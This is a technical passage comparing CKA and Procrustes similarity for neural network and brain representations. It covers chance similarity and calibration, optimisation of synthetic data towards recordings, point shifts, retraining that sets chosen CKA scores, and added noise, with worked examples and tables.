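An average of 0.891 means that the measures usually agree on which models are most alike but still rank some pairs of models differently. The average may be lower in a more varied collection. Nine of the ten models produce vectors with 768 coordinates, and every comparison within a group used the same papers, so differences in vector width could have little effect on the rankings.

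### Dimensions kept before Procrustes

Khaous and Wisniewski reduced both representations to the same number of dimensions before applying Procrustes. They describe this as necessary when the widths differ, but the nuclear-norm formula does not require it. They kept two dimensions for their main results. Keeping ten instead shifted the estimated gap between pretrained models and spectral features by 0.021, which is larger than the 0.0117 gap they measured with two. But the 95% interval for the shift is wide and includes zero, so the data do not show whether the choice changes the gap on average, or in which direction.

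An example shows how it could reverse a ranking. Suppose a reference has two dimensions and we compare two models with it. In model A, the two strongest components match the reference perfectly but hold only 60% of the variance, and the rest is unrelated to the reference. In model B, the two strongest components correlate with those of the reference at 0.9 and hold 95% of the variance. Both models divide the variance between their top two components in the same proportions as the reference.

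If we keep two dimensions, Procrustes similarity is 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If we keep all of them, we multiply each value by the square root of the share of variance in the top two components, which gives 0.775 for A and 0.877 for B. The reduced version ignores everything that A represents besides the reference, while the full version lowers A's score for it. A researcher may want either version, depending on whether this extra content should count.

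The number of inputs also limits how many dimensions a comparison can keep. After centring, k rows span at most k − 1 dimensions, so a comparison of five vowels can keep at most four.

### Similarity by chance

Unrelated layers look alike when inputs are few because, in a wide layer of independent neurons, any two inputs produce nearly perpendicular activations. The Gram matrix then has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so two such matrices are similar whatever the layers compute. Xiong and colleagues trace part of CKA's upward bias to the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. For two unrelated layers that each have d independent neurons of equal variance, CKA on M inputs averages about d/(d + M), and Procrustes similarity is about 0.85√(d/M) when d is much smaller than M. Because chance raises the two scores by different amounts, it can make the measures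 rank pairs of layers differently. With 2,000 inputs, two single-neuron layers with a correlation of 0.2 have a CKA of 0.04 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.2, while two unrelated layers of 100 neurons would score about 0.048 and 0.19. Only CKA would rank the unrelated pair as more similar, and with enough inputs neither measure would.

Recording only some of a layer's neurons can bias CKA in the other direction. Xiong and colleagues show that comparing a layer with itself gives too large a value when the same neuron appears on both sides. CKA has these self-comparisons in its denominator, so overestimating them lowers the score. A brain recording with few inputs and few neurons has both errors, and they need not cancel.

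Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tried to remove chance similarity from both measures. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. They suspected that part of the evidence for it arose because more capable models are also wider and deeper.

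Their method shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that inputs no longer correspond, and recomputes the score many times. It then takes a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

Calibration can change how pairs rank because each pair has its own threshold. For example, a pair with a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20. A second pair with a lower CKA of 0.50 but a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.44, so it ranks higher after calibration.

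Scores also need to be corrected for model depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A deeper model offers more pairs, so its highest score tends to be larger by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues therefore applied each shuffle to all the layers at once, recorded the highest score from each shuffle, and used those scores to set the threshold.

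One study tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, unrelated layers with independent neurons would have a CKA of about 0.89. Real layers have lower effective dimensions, so their chance scores should be lower, but a high uncorrected score may still be weak evidence of similarity.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the capability of the language model:

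| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Both measures lost about half or more of their correlation, and neither kept a clear upward trend. Procrustes was slightly ahead of CKA before calibration and slightly behind after it. These differences are too small to show which measure follows capability better, but someone who used only raw scores would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who calibrated them. Scores based on which inputs are nearest neighbours kept almost all of their correlation, at around 0.85. The researchers conclude that capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are close together, but not about the overall geometry that CKA and Procrustes measure.

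Xiong and colleagues object that calibration, which sets a zero point by resampling, cannot correct the bias from observing only some of the inputs and neurons. Gröger and colleagues argue that their calibration method also reduces the inflation caused by width when two layers are related. Both claims can be true, since a threshold that accounts for chance is not an unbiased estimate of the true similarity. Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in clusters, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles must preserve that structure.

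Searching over layers also affects comparisons of speech models. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that 46% of self-supervised models' advantage over spectral features came from reporting each model at its best layer. Spectral features have only one layer to choose from.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can't interpret a reversal between CKA and Procrustes distance, or compare it with another study, without knowing the following:

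- **The inputs.** A report should say which inputs the study used, how many there were, what rule excluded others, and whether a row is a single item, a token or an average. If rows are categories, it should list them. In the vowel study, four summary statistics of the chosen set explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap.
- **The layers.** If the score is the best of several, the report should say how many pairs the researchers searched.
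- **The dimensions.** These include the width of each layer, any principal components or outlier dimensions that the researchers removed, and the number they kept. For convolutional layers, the report should say whether image positions count as inputs or as neurons.
- **The version of the score.** For Procrustes, this means raw, normalised, squared or angular. For CKA, it means the kernel and any correction for small samples. Centring matters for both.
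- **The level of chance.** Scores from shuffled inputs, calculated for each pair, show how much of an observed similarity would appear between unrelated layers.
- **The uncertainty.** Repeating the comparison with other inputs and training seeds shows whether a reversal is stable. For recordings of a sample of neurons, the resampling should cover inputs and neurons together, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for their own distance.

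## What happens to each score when activations are deliberately changed

Trained networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected a score. Several researchers have therefore changed the activations directly, so that they know exactly how the two matrices differ.

### Optimising random data towards a brain recording

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, began with a practical difficulty. They compared recurrent networks with recordings from monkeys doing the same task, and the similarity measures disagreed about which networks were most like the brain. To find out what produces a high score, they built data that had nothing in it except what the score rewards:

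1. Fill a matrix Y with random Gaussian numbers, in the same shape as the recording X.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every entry of Y, and adjust Y in the direction that raises the score.
3. At each stage, use linear regression to predict each principal component of X from Y. The share of variance explained (R²) measures how well Y has captured that component.
4. Train classifiers on Y to decode what the monkey saw or did.

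Two of the five sets of recordings came from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field of monkeys judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The other three came from the motor cortex during reaching, the inferior temporal cortex during viewing of objects, and visual areas V1 and V2 during viewing of textures.

Cloos and colleagues counted a component as captured once its R² was halfway between its starting value and its maximum. Both measures captured the strongest component first, but Procrustes captured weak components at a much lower score than CKA did. When the researchers replaced a recording with random numbers with the same variance along each component, the capture scores hardly changed. The variance spectrum therefore explains most of the result, so the result should carry over to artificial networks with similar spectra.

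The gradients show why the order of learning differs. The gradient of the nuclear norm of S is the reference itself, rotated to fit Y, so it pulls all the components towards their targets at the same relative pace. The gradient of CKA's numerator is proportional to K_X Y, which amplifies each pattern already present in Y in proportion to that component's variance. A component with a hundredth of the top variance grows at a hundredth of the rate. (Cloos and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so this is only a guide to their runs.)

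A reference with two components is enough to see how large the gap can be. Suppose the second has r times the variance of the first, and Y has captured only the first. Cloos and colleagues convert each angle into a score by dividing it by 90° and subtracting the result from 1. For Procrustes the angle is arctan(√r), and for CKA it is arctan(r):

| r | CKA | Angular CKA score | Procrustes similarity | Angular Procrustes score |
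|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.608 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.937 |

If the second component has a tenth of the first one's variance, CKA reaches 0.995 before the second component appears at all, while the angular Procrustes score is only 0.805 at that point. When the two variances are equal, the scores agree, and in the experiments with equal variances both measures captured both components at similar scores.

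Part of the gap comes from the arccosine, which enlarges differences between values close to 1. Cloos and colleagues report that the angular form of CKA is more sensitive to weak components than CKA, and the missing component does lower angular CKA by 0.063, compared with 0.005 for CKA. But angular CKA ranks every pair the same way as CKA, and its gradient points in the same direction. Applying the arccosine to both measures shrinks the gap at r = 0.1 from 0.19 to 0.13.

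### What a score of 0.9 guarantees

In the frontal eye field recordings, the classifiers decoded the monkey's response, the direction and colour of the dots, and the cue. At a CKA of 0.9, they decoded all four less accurately from the synthetic data than from the real neurons, but at an angular Procrustes score of about 0.9, they did equally well on both.

That comparison is unfair to CKA because the two scores use different scales. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 means an angle of 9° and a Procrustes similarity of 0.988. For two single neurons, where the measures always rank pairs identically, that corresponds to a CKA of 0.976. The project's website has better evidence. Cloos and colleagues report there that decoding from the CKA-optimised data stayed below the level of the frontal eye field recordings even as CKA approached 1, which a difference in scale cannot explain. They also warn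 against any universal threshold, since an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for the prefrontal data, while the frontal eye field data needed more than 0.8. These scores correspond to Procrustes similarities of 0.71 and 0.95.

In a further experiment, Cloos and colleagues found that high Procrustes similarity comes with high CKA, but high CKA does not necessarily come with high Procrustes similarity. They chose a grid of target values for the two scores and optimised Y to come as close as possible to each pair. The scores Y passed through during optimisation show which combinations are possible. In the short conference version, Cloos, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state that an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guarantees a CKA above 0.9, whereas a CKA of 0.9 allows a wide range of Procrustes scores.

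Some of this asymmetry again comes from the measures' different scales. Two single neurons with a CKA of 0.9 have an angular Procrustes score of 0.795, so the same statement about 0.9 would hold even if the two measures always ranked pairs identically. The more important finding is how wide the range is. It narrows to a single value when CKA is exactly 1, because the two Gram matrices are then proportional and Procrustes similarity is also 1.

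The guarantee in the other direction depends on the reference. An angular score of 0.9 makes 1 − P² equal to 0.0245. Putting that into the earlier bound on CKA, with the smallest possible R_Δ of 2, gives

CKA ≥ 1 − 0.0245 × √(R(K_X) R(K_Y))

CKA must therefore be at least 0.9 if the geometric mean of the effective dimensions is 4 or less. At 20, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.5. The guarantee fails for the earlier pair of 768-component layers that differ mainly in one component, which has an angular Procrustes score of 0.91 and a CKA of 0.72. The optimiser's failure to reach a combination during the search also doesn't prove that the combination is impossible. The asymmetry is reasonable to expect in recordings where a few components dominate, but it doesn't hold in general.

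### Moving some of the points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a change that lowers CKA without affecting what a classifier can do. They copied a layer's activations, divided the points into two groups, and moved one group a distance c in a fixed direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the network's output stays the same.

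Their theorem gives the limit of CKA as c grows. The proof is short in terms of B, the share of the original layer's variance that lies between the two groups' means. When c is very large, the moved copy has in effect one component, which records only the group each point belongs to. Let u be that pattern across the inputs, scaled to length 1. S then has a single nonzero singular value, proportional to the length of Xᵀu, and ‖Xᵀu‖² is B times ‖X‖_F². Dividing by the appropriate norms gives

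CKA → B × √R(K_X)

Procrustes similarity → √B

Davari and colleagues derive only the first limit, but the second follows from the same calculation, so Procrustes similarity is also vulnerable to this change. If one typical point out of 10,000 moves far enough, B is about 0.0001 and Procrustes similarity falls to about 0.01, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another.

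The measures behave very differently before they reach the limit. In one test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. CKA soon fell below 0.2. They did not compute Procrustes scores, but both can be worked out from the cubes' variances:

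| Distance moved | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.06 |

For scale, two random points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart. Deleting 500 of the 1,000 dimensions would give a score of about 0.71 on both measures. CKA therefore ranks this halved copy as closer to the original than a copy in which one cube has moved by 10, while Procrustes similarity ranks them in the opposite order. This is the same reversal as in the flat-spectrum case, but here it comes from moving points. Once the cube has moved by 50, both measures rank the halved copy as closer.

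Davari and colleagues repeated the test on the activations of 10,000 training images in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved one class at a time in a direction that did not cross class boundaries. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and moved activations. Moving just one image also lowered CKA sharply, but the image had to move much farther.

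They also multiplied their artificial activations by random invertible matrices and found that CKA dropped to nearly zero even when the matrix entries were small. Because CKA ignores overall scale, the drop depends on the ratio of the entries' mean to their standard deviation, not on their size. For 1,000 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a matrix whose entries have a mean of zero gives a CKA of about 0.71 and a Procrustes similarity of about 0.85. If the mean equals the standard deviation, the matrix adds one very strong component shared by all the neurons. CKA then falls to about 0.06, but Procrustes similarity falls only to about 0.62.

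### Retraining a network to produce a chosen CKA

These tests edit a layer's activations directly. Davari and colleagues also showed that they could change a network's CKA scores almost at will by retraining it. They started with a trained network and a target heatmap of the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then retrained the network to reproduce its original outputs while matching the target heatmap. The procedure gave less weight to matching the heatmap whenever accuracy dropped too far.

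The original network was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. A version trained to have high CKA between its first and last layers scored 85.4%, one with high CKA between all layers 85.5%, and one with low CKA between all layers 85.4%. Their average accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C stayed within half a percentage point of the original network's 66.0%. Other versions had CKA heatmaps that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. In wide ResNets, retraining removed the block structure, produced the heatmap of a narrow network, and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The method worked less well on a vision transformer, which lost 3.5 points when trained for low CKA between all blocks.

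The training objective did not specify how the network should reach its CKA target. The researchers plotted the last hidden layer of the version with high CKA throughout and found that a set of points from a single class had moved far away in one direction, much as in their theorem.

They report no Procrustes scores for these networks, but a simple case suggests that Procrustes similarity can also be inflated this way, though it is much harder to raise than CKA. If two unrelated layers each have an effective dimension of 10 and the same new component is added to both, that component needs about 0.95 times each layer's original variance to bring CKA to 0.9, and 9 times the original variance to bring Procrustes similarity to 0.9.

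Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA alongside other measures, including Procrustes, especially for models whose training is unknown. They acknowledge that some of their changes may be rare in practice. Retraining shows that CKA does not determine accuracy, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such misleading scores.

### Adding noise

Suppose the reference has one axis of variance 1, and a copy keeps that axis but has extra variance v spread equally over d new axes. S has one nonzero singular value, which is 1 in these units. The copy's total variance is 1 + v, and the sum of its squared variances is 1 + d(v/d)², or 1 + v²/d. Therefore

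CKA = 1 / √(1 + v²/d)

Procrustes similarity = 1 / √(1 + v)

With 100 new axes, the scores are:

| Added variance v | Variance of each new axis | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

When half of the copy's variance is noise (v = 1), CKA is still 0.995. CKA falls to the level of Procrustes similarity only when each noise axis is as strong as the original axis, and it drops below Procrustes similarity when the noise axes are stronger than that.

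Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the effect of very strong noise. They wanted to train recurrent networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to an earlier network. If the penalty used CKA, the new network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and reduce the penalty by filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

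They modelled this with a reference that uses k dimensions and a copy that adds strong random noise in many other dimensions. On M inputs, CKA falls to at most about √(k/M). Procrustes similarity has the same upper limit because the noise's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the fidelity depend only on the sum of the square roots of the reference's variances. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, both scores are at most about 0.1, even though the copy contains the entire original solution.

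The paper's calculation assumes more noise dimensions than inputs, but its networks had only 128 neurons, while a training batch for one task had 3,200 rows (32 trials of 100 time steps). With 10 equal dimensions of signal and 118 of noise, CKA would fall further than Procrustes similarity, to about 0.01 compared with about 0.055.

Qian and Pehlevan penalised accurate linear prediction of the old network's activity from the new network's. Adding noise to the new network's activity leaves this prediction perfect but makes prediction of the new activity from the old poor. CKA and Procrustes similarity don't distinguish the two directions because they are symmetric. Adding noise components to a layer gives the same score as starting with the noisy layer and deleting them, so neither score reveals whether a layer has gained irrelevant activity or lost something it needed.

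### Missed and exaggerated changes

When noise with total variance v is spread evenly over d axes and added to a reference with total variance 1 and effective dimension R, Procrustes similarity is still 1/√(1 + v), but CKA becomes 1/√(1 + Rv²/d). With R = 10 and v = 1, Procrustes similarity is 0.71 however many axes the noise covers, while CKA is 0.995 for 1,000 axes and 0.30 for one. Moving one point out of 10,000 by 100 times the typical distance from the centre has roughly the same effect as the one-axis noise.

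CKA misses changes spread over many weak directions, even when they remove information that a probe could have used. It exaggerates a change that creates one strong direction, even if that change comes from a single input. Procrustes similarity depends on how much variance changed, regardless of how the change is distributed across directions. It therefore exaggerates weak, widespread noise that need not affect a readout, and it can miss the loss of a small but important component.

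Neither measure changes when activations are rotated, which is a drawback for anyone who studies individual neurons. Raju tested how consistently random halves of a layer's neurons reproduce the same pattern of distances between inputs. Rotating one layer onto its principal components reduced this consistency from 0.903 to nearly zero. CKA between the original and rotated layers remained exactly 1, as Procrustes similarity must too.
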